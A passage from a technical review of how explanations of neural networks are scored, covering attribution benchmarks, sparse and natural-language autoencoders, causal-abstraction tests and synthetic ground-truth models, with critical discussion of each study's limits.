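| Explainer | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Words removed before the decision changes (low is good) |
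|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.2% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 28.1% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 36.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 39.6% |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 40.6% |
| Vanilla Gradients | 0.327 | 0.108 | 54.5% |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 72.3% |

The search took 4.4 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME. A version that kept only one candidate at each step took 0.4 seconds and still beat LIME on the difference between the two scores. So computing time is no reason for anyone who accepts these scores to use another method.

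Zhou and Shah also looked for signs of Goodhart's law. Removing the word that the search ranked most important changed the decision 25.0 per cent of the time, slightly less often than with occlusion (26.4) and LIME (25.5). When they added random noise to the rankings, the search's results on two scores worsened a little faster than the other methods' but remained better. They conclude that the search exploits the model only slightly, if at all.

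This evidence is weaker than it looks because all of these scores apply the same principle, that removing an important word should change the output a lot. Any fault in that principle would affect them all. They also all remove words by deleting them, which can leave a sentence that is ungrammatical and unlike anything in the training data. Zhou and Shah acknowledge this problem but keep the practice because it is common. Another score, which adds words back and checks that the model's confidence rises steadily, ranked random explanations above every real method. Zhou and Shah attribute this to a flaw in the score, but it also shows that a reasonable-sounding score can be useless.

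In their most informative test, they replaced the reviews' labels with random ones, planted words that revealed the new labels, and retrained the model, which then had to rely on the planted words. When there was only one planted word per sentence, beam search, LIME and occlusion all found every one. When the clue was a whole planted sentence that appeared in only one class, beam search found 92 per cent of the words and LIME found 84. When the clue was a choice between common words, such as "a" for one label and "the" for the other, beam search found only 54 to 60 per cent of them, while SHAP found 62 to 65. Zhou and Shah suggest that deleting "a" does not produce the sentence the model would have seen with the other label, so the optimised scores don't reflect what "a" contributed.

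An explainer cannot find a perfect result on this test by searching, because it does not know which words the researchers planted. The first construction still defines an unbeatable explainer, but nobody could run it without knowing those words. The test is limited because researchers can plant only certain kinds of mechanism. Zhou and Shah would instead judge explanations by "demonstrable utility", meaning that people do some practical task measurably better with an explanation than without it.

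### A score and an explainer from the same source

Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026) propose a score and a matching explainer together in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*. They study heatmaps, which give each pixel of an image an importance between 0 and 1. They object that the usual deletion and insertion scores barely distinguish a compact heatmap from one that covers much more than it needs to. A heatmap also gets a worse deletion score when another part of the image is enough for the same prediction, much as clearing one of the two missed payments in the lender example changes nothing.

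Their own score, Minimality-Sufficiency Integration or MSI, rewards a heatmap if the classifier is accurate when it sees only the highlighted pixels and inaccurate when it sees only the others. It then subtracts the fraction of the image that the heatmap highlights. To produce heatmaps that do well on this, Singh and colleagues attach a small network called LAX to the classifier and train it with the loss

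loss = error on the masked image + λ × entropy of the heatmap

where the entropy is low when the heatmap concentrates on a few places. This approximates the two parts of MSI in a form suitable for training.

LAX has the highest MSI in every experiment, as one would expect, since it was trained for this score and the rival methods were not. On pictures of digits with added noise, it scores 0.58 and the best of five rivals scores 0.13. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it scores 0.01 and the best rival −0.21. These margins show mainly that the training worked. LAX also led on the insertion and deletion scores on the digits, which is better evidence for it. On CIFAR-10, however, its deletion score was much worse than that of an older method, Grad-CAM (0.58 against 0.38, where lower is better). Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the photographs contain several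 informative regions, which MSI handles better. They may be right, but their explanation assumes that MSI is the better score, which the comparison was meant to help establish.

Two details of the method also call for caution. MSI depends on a threshold for counting a pixel as highlighted, and Singh and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold that gives the highest MSI. The loss compares the classifier's output on the masked image with the correct label, rather than with its output on the full image. When the classifier is wrong, training therefore favours a heatmap that leads it to the correct label over one that explains the mistake.

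### What the loss of a sparse autoencoder rewards

With sparse autoencoders, the score comes first and the explanation is whatever minimises it. The autoencoder rewrites an activation x as

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where dⱼ is the direction of feature *j*, zⱼ is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the directions, and the encoder that computes the activities, to minimise

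loss = average of [‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)]

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, which is never negative, and λ sets the balance between them. Many newer versions replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active features.

The formula doesn't measure whether an autoencoder's features match the directions the network uses. Researchers hope that the features with the lowest loss will match, but sometimes the wrong features have a lower loss. Suppose a network represents "red" and "round" by two perpendicular directions, and its activation for a picture of a tomato contains one unit of each. Two features along those directions rebuild the activation exactly, with a total activity of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them also rebuilds it exactly, with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. An autoencoder with a spare feature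 can therefore lower its loss by learning "red and round", even if the network treats colour and shape separately.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders that reconstruct activations well also find the correct features. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. They then trained four popular types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 features and the right level of sparsity. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as happens in real networks, all four types explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true directions and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent. The directions they recovered were almost entirely the most common ones.

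Korznikov and colleagues built these activations as sparse sums of directions, as an autoencoder assumes, so the test was favourable in that respect. But the reconstruction explained only 71 per cent of the variance, and an autoencoder that reconstructed the activations almost perfectly might also recover more of the directions.

### Random baselines

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers supplement reconstruction with other scores. Korznikov and colleagues examined three. The first measures how well a language model's label for a feature predicts the feature's activity. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that such a score depends on the labeller's skill as well as on the feature. The second, sparse probing, finds the one feature that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how well it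 separates them. The third, causal editing, replaces some of the features active on "Paris" with those active on "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether these scores detect learning by comparing ordinary autoencoders with versions that could learn only in part. They trained each autoencoder, with 73,728 features, on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. In the "frozen decoder" version, the feature directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns when to use them. In the "frozen encoder" version, the encoder, which determines which inputs activate each feature, stays random. In the "soft-frozen decoder" version, the feature directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

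The soft-frozen version came close to the ordinary one. In one comparison it explained 79 per cent of the variance, against 85 per cent for the ordinary version. In another, its labels scored 0.88, against 0.90. In causal editing it matched or slightly exceeded the ordinary version. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that scoring well on these measures is not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

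However, "near its random starting point" is a looser restriction than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, so up to 36 per cent of a direction's squared length can come from training. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of these activations are almost perpendicular, so moving one by 37 degrees can bring it far closer to any given target than chance would. All the versions also began from the same random directions, and Korznikov and colleagues observed that directions tend to stay near their starting values even in ordinary training. The soft-frozen and ordinary autoencoders may therefore have scored alike because they were alike, which would raise as much concern about ordinary training as about the scores.

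The fully frozen versions give a cleaner comparison, and they did clearly worse on two of the scores. They explained 58 to 60 per cent of the variance, and in causal editing the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary autoencoder. Training therefore improves both scores, although random directions do surprisingly well. It makes little difference to sparse probing. At one level of sparsity, the frozen decoder and the ordinary version both scored 0.70, where guessing would give 0.50. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

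Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the target model but still trained the autoencoder. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A second language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder. It then read passages with certain words marked and used only the label to judge whether those words had activated the feature. For the largest model, the labels did about as well on the random network as on the trained one.

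Another experiment by Heap and colleagues suggests that the labels do carry some information. They fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that the same word looked different every time it appeared. The labels then did little better than chance. So the score does detect whether something in the text predicts a feature's activity. But a text has patterns of this kind before any network processes it, and a random network can pass them on. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts. A label such as "the word *river*" could be perfectly accurate for a random network without telling us anything about what a network learns in training.

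The result also varies with model size. In the smallest Pythia models, the random networks scored noticeably lower, and a 2023 study of single-layer networks found that label scores distinguished trained networks from random ones well. So the scores can detect training in some cases, but a high score on a large model may not reflect training.

These failures also matter for comparisons between autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard suite of tests, and advised researchers to stop using two of its scores. The other scores varied more between repeated measurements of the same autoencoder, and distinguished less well between better and worse autoencoders, than researchers had assumed. The loss also does not determine a single set of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose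 (2026) trained autoencoders on the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that only 30 per cent of the features were the same.

### When the explainer and the score train each other

Natural language autoencoders use both constructions at once. If ĥ(*z*) is the activation that the reconstructor predicts from the description *z*, the verbaliser's reward is

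r = −‖*h* − ĥ(*z*)‖²

Training then adjusts the verbaliser towards descriptions with a higher reward, while adjusting the reconstructor to make better predictions from the descriptions the verbaliser has just written. The scoring therefore changes as the verbaliser changes. The two can develop a private code, in which a false phrase is rewarded because the reconstructor has learned what it stands for.

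The amount of false detail in descriptions did not fall during training, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had reason to expect it would. Deleting true claims from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so true claims should have been rewarded more. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) shows how little the reward constrains the text. Before reconstruction training, the verbaliser learns to write by imitating Claude's guesses about what the target model might be thinking. Zhang and Turner replaced these guesses with implausible ones. After training, the autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as accurately as a normal one, even though 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible.

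A single score cannot show whether a description is informative but false, or true but badly written. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, therefore evaluated descriptions with three automated judges, all run on the same language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but with different information:

- The utility judge sees only the description and has to answer questions from it. Some concern the source text, such as its topic or tense. Others ask which of ten passages came next, or whether the target model went on to answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.
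- The source-support judge sees the description and the text that the target model was reading. It splits the description into separate claims and marks each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
- The writing judge sees only the description and counts unclear wording, contradictions and needless repetition.

One of their examples shows why these can diverge. The target model was processing a sentence that gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was about someone's real name, but it gave three invented names. A reader could tell from it what kind of sentence the model had been given but would be badly misled about the person.

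Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three models and also tested versions Anthropic had released. In the table, "Reconstruction" means their own training with the reward above, and "Flow-NLA" is an alternative they propose.

| Target model | Training | Questions about the text | Next passage | Model's behaviour | Claims without support | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
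| Qwen2.5-7B | Anthropic's release | 79.4% | 98.0% | 82.7% | 92.6% | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reconstruction | 79.7% | 97.6% | 74.9% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 96.6% | 72.9% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Anthropic's release | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.4% | 83.1% | 1.78 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Reconstruction | 84.2% | 96.2% | 82.4% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 96.2% | 84.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
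| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Reconstruction | 77.5% | 96.0% | 73.6% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 95.4% | 69.6% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

The descriptions lead to mostly correct answers, yet for every autoencoder trained with the reconstruction reward, at least three-quarters of the claims in the descriptions have no support in the source text. Both tendencies grew during training. To check that the descriptions contained more than the general topic, Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that called for opposite answers to the same question. Given a description of the right text, the utility judge assigned the correct answer a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 at the start of the reconstruction training and 0.68 to 0.82 later on (our conversion from average log-probabilities). Without a description, the judge was at chance. An index that combined unsupported claims with writing defects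 also rose with reconstruction accuracy, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96, but two quantities that both rise during training will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction has to bring more false detail.

The judges also have limits. A claim counts as supported if the source text backs it up, whether or not it is faithful to the target model. If the model had misread a name, a description that accurately reported the misreading would count as contradicted. The utility judge would give a high score to a description that merely stated the answer to a likely question without explaining anything. Because one language model fills all three roles, its mistakes could affect every column of the table.

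### Changing the reward

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward, which can give no credit to a true and informative description. Natural language autoencoders scale every activation to length 1. If μ is the average of the activations that fit a description, the smallest average error that any reconstructor can achieve is

2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose the activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. Without a description, the average is zero and the error is 2. The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but east and west cancel out, so the average is still zero, the error is still 2, and the verbaliser's score doesn't improve.

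Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor the activation with random noise added, and the reconstructor uses the description to help remove the noise. If the noisy activation lies between north and east, the description "east or west" shows that the original was east. The reward adds up the errors over many levels of noise, so any description that narrows down the possible activations can raise the reward, even if it leaves their average unchanged.

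With this reward, the share of unsupported claims was 8 to 17 percentage points lower than with ordinary reconstruction training, and the descriptions had fewer writing defects. The utility judge's results were about the same on average, but predictions of model behaviour got slightly worse for two of the three models. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the runs make it hard to attribute these changes to the reward alone. Even the best Flow-NLA descriptions still consisted mostly of unsupported claims, because the reward still measures how well a description identifies an activation.

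Lek and colleagues warn that rewarding the verbaliser for claims that the source text supports would bias its descriptions away from what the activation alone can reveal. Such a reward would also turn the source-support judge into another training target, so a low rate of unsupported claims would be much weaker evidence that the descriptions were true.

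## When several conflicting explanations pass the same test

Most of the scores described so far compare a network's outputs or measure how well an explanation can rebuild its activations. Researchers who study circuits can use a stricter test that also checks the steps between input and output. The Dallas experiment, which swapped Texas for California, was an informal version of this test. If only one explanation of a network could pass such a test, it would make little difference which explainer had found it.

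The XOR function is simple enough to show how the test works. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Here are two algorithms for it:

- Either-not-both: (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂)
- One-alone: (x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₂)

They agree on every input but calculate different things on the way to the answer.

| x₁ | x₂ | Either | Both | Only x₁ | Only x₂ | XOR |
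|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The interchange test compares these intermediate steps:

1. State a high-level algorithm, including its intermediate variables.
2. Map each variable to a part of the network, such as a single unit.
3. Run the network on one input, called the source, and record the activation of the part that stands for one of the variables.
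4. Run the network on another input, called the base, but overwrite that part with the recorded activation.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm and check whether the two outputs agree.

Suppose a network has an "either" unit, which turns on if x₁ + x₂ is above 0.5, and a "both" unit, which turns on if x₁ + x₂ is above 1.5. Its output is 1 if "either" is on and "both" is off. To test the either-not-both algorithm, we can run the algorithm and the network on a base input, (0, 0), but give "either" the value it has on a source input, (1, 1). The algorithm now has either = 1 and both = 0, so it returns 1, and so does the network. The two agree for all 16 pairs of source and base.

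To test the one-alone algorithm, we might map "only x₁" to the "either" unit. With the same source and base, the algorithm returns 0 but the network returns 1. The two agree on only 10 of the 16 pairs, and no other mapping would make them agree on all 16. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce identical activations in the hidden units, so nothing in those units can represent "only x₁".

The share of pairs that agree is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is 1 for either-not-both and 0.625 for this version of one-alone. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if some mapping makes the two match under every swap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a related test, causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. If either-not-both is right, exchanging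 activations between (0, 1) and (1, 0) should leave the behaviour unchanged.

### Two algorithms in one network

The test picked out one algorithm because this network was too small for the other. In a slightly larger network, both can pass the test. Suppose its first hidden layer has units for "only x₁", "only x₂" and "both". Its second hidden layer has an "either" unit, which turns on if any of those three is on, and a new "both" unit, which turns on if the earlier "both" unit is on and the other two are off. The output is 1 if the second layer's "either" is on and its "both" is off.

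The one-alone algorithm has an IIA of 1 in the first hidden layer, and either-not-both has an IIA of 1 in the second. A researcher who tested only one layer would find an explanation with a perfect score and have no reason to look for another.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated how often conflicting explanations pass the same test in trained networks. They count two explanations as conflicting if both have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but either give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They used very small networks so that they could check every possible explanation of a certain kind. Their main example, trained to compute XOR, had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output.

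They searched the network in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they deleted everything outside a candidate circuit and checked whether the rest still computed XOR. 85 circuits did. For each one, they listed every reading of its units as logic gates that was consistent with the activations, and found 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total. In the algorithm-first search, they started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of units that could stand for the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm.

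The larger of these totals is weaker evidence than it seems, because the circuit-first search involves no swaps. Méloux and colleagues list the readings of one circuit in another XOR network, and two of them differ only in the output unit. If *a* and *b* are the units that feed into it, one reading is "NOT *a*" and the other is "*b* AND NOT *a*". These disagree only when *a* and *b* are both 0, and no input produces that combination. A swap that takes *a* from one input and *b* from another would produce it and show which reading is right. Many of the other readings may conflict only because nobody ran the test that would separate them.

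The algorithm-first search does use swaps. In that second network, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR, and only four had a mapping that passed. One-alone was not among them. Two of the four are really the same calculation, since one maps "both" to the unit that the other maps to "NOT both". The other two add a redundant step. The location of "either" was still ambiguous, since two different units could each represent it.

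Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one mapping that passed, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four functions did not reduce it significantly further. This suggests that spare capacity is part of the reason networks have so many explanations.

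Nobody can search a large network this way, but Méloux and colleagues examined part of a bigger one, which distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their behaviour. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. This doesn't show how many explanations a language model has, and swaps might rule out many of these circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that a circuit in a language model typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour, and that several redundant pathways often contribute to the same behaviour. Researchers studying language models therefore usually compare imperfect explanations, which makes it even harder to single one out.

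### When any algorithm fits

So far each variable has corresponded to one or more units. Networks often spread information over many units, so researchers usually let the mapping combine them. They use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They then swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back into activations. Distributed alignment search, the standard method, trains the alignment map so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's.

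Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit on the alignment map, this test is empty. Any algorithm that solves the task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with texts and digital images;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
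- in every layer, some activations lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with a unit to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task correctly.

The theorem covers swaps that use values some input can produce, which are the ones researchers make in practice.

The proof shows how the choice of map can create a match between the network and the algorithm. Every input has its own activations, so we can define the new coordinates so that each one alone identifies the input. We can then read any variable of the algorithm from any coordinate. Swapping coordinates between inputs usually gives a combination that no input produces. The map can convert this combination into any unused activations, so we choose some that make the network return the algorithm's answer. There are always enough unused activations, because there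 are uncountably many possible activations and only countably many inputs and swaps.

The theorem does not apply to the small network with only "either" and "both" units because (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden activations. In a trained network, the weights on x₁ and x₂ would rarely be exactly equal, so the two inputs would produce slightly different activations. An unrestricted map could use that difference to represent "only x₁", even if the later layers did not use it.

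Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find such maps. In one task, the network receives two pairs of number lists and has to determine whether the lists match in both pairs or in neither. One candidate algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. The algorithm's IIA fell substantially in the network's third layer with linear maps, which can only rotate the coordinates, but was close to perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80 per cent even on a network with random weights.

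The other task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Given a sentence about Juana and Kristi in which Kristi gives something away, the model must name Juana as the recipient. The algorithm checks whether the two names appear in the same order each time and uses this to choose the answer. Only the larger models learned the task, but the non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100 per cent on untrained models of every size. The untrained models had no algorithm for the task, so these results are evidence that a powerful map can produce the match by itself. This evidence is separate from the theorem, which applies only to networks that solve the task.

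Two results limit the conclusion. An algorithm that copied the first list of numbers before computing the answer scored about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was not powerful enough, since the network did seem to retain the list. In the names task, the maps failed on names that had not appeared in their training. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

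### Restricting the map

An obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones. The Pythia results give this some support. On the largest model, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance, whereas the IIA of the most complex maps was nearly perfect throughout. A researcher using linear maps would have been much less likely to find the algorithm in an untrained network.

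But this choice assumes that networks represent information along straight directions. That is often a good approximation, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence of exceptions, such as language models that represent days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A linear test could reject a correct explanation of such a network. It would also favour explainers built on the same assumption, such as sparse autoencoders.

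Linear maps may also perform part of the task themselves, since their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues find the linear hypothesis intuitively appealing here but say they cannot justify that intuition formally. They recommend linear maps if there is reason to think the features are linear. Otherwise, they say, researchers have to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity, and no principle determines how to weigh the two. *Position* (2026) calls more modestly for researchers to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. That would help readers compare results, but they would still have to decide which assumptions to accept.

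Another option is to allow complex maps but test them on new cases. This would have ruled out the maps that failed on unfamiliar names. But the same kind of map worked on new sentences with familiar names, so the result depends on how much the new cases differ from the old ones.

Restricting the alignment map doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues assigned variables directly to groups of units, without distributed alignment maps, and still found several explanations with perfect scores. Preferring the shortest explanation would break some of these ties, but they doubt that one extra unit justifies rejecting an entirely different explanation.

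### Accepting several explanations

Perhaps we don't need to choose just one explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between three levels of explanation for an information-processing system. For the XOR network, an explanation at each level can be true at the same time: "it detects whether exactly one input is on" describes the goal of the computation, "either, not both" describes an algorithm, and the matrix multiplications describe how the hardware carries it out.

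This doesn't reconcile either-not-both with one-alone, since both are algorithms. In the network with two hidden layers, we could still accept both as partial accounts, one for each layer, and combine them into a fuller one. Some of the conflicts that Méloux and colleagues counted may be like this, but existing tests don't help much to distinguish them from deeper conflicts. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) calls causal abstraction a "hard" equivalence, because one model either is an abstraction of another or is not. Causal abstraction doesn't measure how much two successful explanations differ, so a change of labels can count as much as a change of algorithm.

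A more pragmatic view is that it doesn't matter which explanation is true so long as it helps people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues cite a dispute over distributed alignment search as an example. Critics argued that the method's swaps could activate dormant pathways, which play no part in the network's normal behaviour, and so misrepresent how the network works. Defenders replied, in part, that the resulting explanations still let researchers predict and manipulate the network's behaviour.

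That is a good defence if people need only the kinds of prediction already tested. But "NOT *a*" and "*b* AND NOT *a*" made the same predictions for every input and different ones for a swap. Someone who plans to edit a network needs to know the effects of changes that nobody has tried yet, and two explanations that have passed the same tests may predict different effects. Physicists can use either the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian version of classical mechanics because the two give identical predictions, but researchers who find two circuits in a language model usually have no guarantee that the circuits will do the same. Conflicting explanations also arise outside exhaustive searches. For example, researchers have proposed rival accounts of networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic.

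### Whether a network contains its own explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a stronger position. Their Explanatory View Hypothesis is that networks contain explanations of their own behaviour. They contrast this with treating a network as an oracle, whose answers one can trust only because of its track record. They hold that a network that generalises has learned structure in the world from its training data, and that the ur-explanation is the one idealised account of its behaviour in terms of that structure.

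This gives a definite target to explanatory faithfulness, their requirement that an explanation match the network's activations layer by layer. The definition doesn't refer to the explainer, so it is a serious candidate for a neutral standard. It is also stricter in one respect than the interchange test, which can ignore any part of the network the explanation doesn't mention. In the XOR network with two hidden layers, one-alone leaves out the second layer's units and either-not-both leaves out the first layer's. The definition would favour an account that covered both layers. Méloux and colleagues likewise suggest that an explanation should have to account for all of the network's states, with a justification for anything it leaves out.

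However, the definition compares the explanation's steps with the network's activations as if they were in the same form. An algorithm produces statements such as "either = 1", whereas a layer of a real network produces a list of numbers. Someone has to specify which numbers count as "either = 1", which is the same problem as choosing an alignment map. If any translation between the two is allowed, Sutter and colleagues' theorem suggests that we may learn little about the network from a close match. Restricting the translations makes the definition depend on whatever assumption justifies the restriction.

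The result also depends on how close a match the definition requires. If the match must be perfect, the best explanation is again the network's own arithmetic. If the definition allows some error so that shorter explanations can qualify, several may do so. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that only one of these matches the ur-explanation. But researchers have no separate copy of the ur-explanation to check against, so even if it is unique, they need another way to recognise it.

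## Checking explanations against models with a known answer

Researchers can build a small model to fit an explanation they have chosen, so they know the right answer in advance. They then run several explanation methods on the model and measure how closely each result matches the chosen explanation. *Tracr* (2023) compares interpretability without such models to inventing a microscope lens and never trying it on a known shape. Zhou and Shah's experiment with planted words was a simple version of this test.

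### Planting an answer for attributions

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, use computer-drawn pictures of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw 50,000 training pictures, including some of birds with parts missing.
2. Train a network to name the species. If a bird lacks some parts, every species that has the remaining parts counts as a correct answer.
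3. Redraw a test picture without one of the parts, and record how far the network's output for the species falls. This fall is the part's true importance.
4. Run an explainer on the original picture, add up the importance it gives to the pixels of each part, and compare these totals with the true values.

Because the training set includes incomplete birds, this test avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs that affected the word-deletion scores.

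The drop measured in the third step is what occlusion calculates, so this definition of importance shares occlusion's weakness. If the network can recognise a species by either its beak or its tail, neither counts as important. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a simplified model that handles each part separately, which the real network might not do.

They tested 24 combinations of network and explainer on this and several other scores. BagNet, a network that examines small patches of the image separately and adds up the evidence, scored best overall. They suggest that this structure suits the way attribution maps present a decision. Among explainers that work with any network, Integrated Gradients did best on average. All the methods were better at finding the important parts than at ranking them.

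Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extend this design to three other kinds of data:

- Silhouettes: they merge each bird's parts into a black-and-white shape. Some species differ only in colour, which leaves 47. To remove a part, they set its pixels to the background value.
- Time series: they follow the outline of the silhouette and record each point's distance from the centre. To remove the wings, they delete them from the picture and trace the outline again, measuring from the same centre.
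- Tables: each input has three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/100. The label is 1 if 0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) is above 0.6. The true importance of a feature is the fall in the trained network's output when that feature drops by one step.

The next table gives the average similarity between each explainer's attributions and the true ones. Similarity is the summed overlap between the two sets of attributions, with each set expressed as shares of its total, so 1 is a perfect match.

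| Explainer | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP (better of two versions) | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

On silhouettes, five of the six methods score within 0.04 of each other, and another measure reverses the order. That measure is how well an attribution separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones, and 0.5 is chance level. LIME, last in the table, gets 0.93, and Gradient gets 0.50. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that LIME first divided the picture into segments, which helped it ignore the background. So even when the true answer is fixed, someone has to choose how to measure closeness to it.

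They conclude that methods that perturb the input suit time series particularly well. But every method they ran on time series perturbs the input, so the experiment provides no comparison with gradient methods.

### How the definition of truth can choose the winner

Gradient's result on the tables is the clearest win, and it comes largely from how the designers defined the correct answer. They measured the effect of lowering a feature by 1/100, which is almost what a gradient measures. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP instead compared the input with a baseline of 0.

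For example, suppose the model's output is the weighted sum of sines itself, and the input is (1, 0.5, 1). For a sum like this, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the same attributions, shown in the last column.

| Feature | Truth (one step down) | Gradient | Comparison with 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2% | 0% | 62% |
| x₂ | 97% | 100% | 22% |
| x₃ | 1% | 0% | 16% |
| Similarity to the truth | 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 |

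The sine curve is flat at the top, so a small reduction in x₁ barely changes the sum. But setting x₁ to 0 would lower the sum from 0.80 to 0.30 and change the label, while setting x₂ to 0 would leave the sum at 0.63, still above the threshold. Someone who wants to know why this input has the label 1 could reasonably prefer the last column, even though it has by far the worst score.

The number of steps in Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' definition has much the same effect as a baseline, although they count it as an advantage that the definition needs none. If each feature could only be 0 or 1, one step down from 1 would be 0, and for the input (1, 1, 1) the true explanation would exactly match the one given by comparison with 0.

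They also see the different winners on different data as support for Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem. But the definition of truth changed along with the data, from removing a whole part to lowering a number by 1/100, so it is hard to tell which change led to the different winners.

### Planting a circuit

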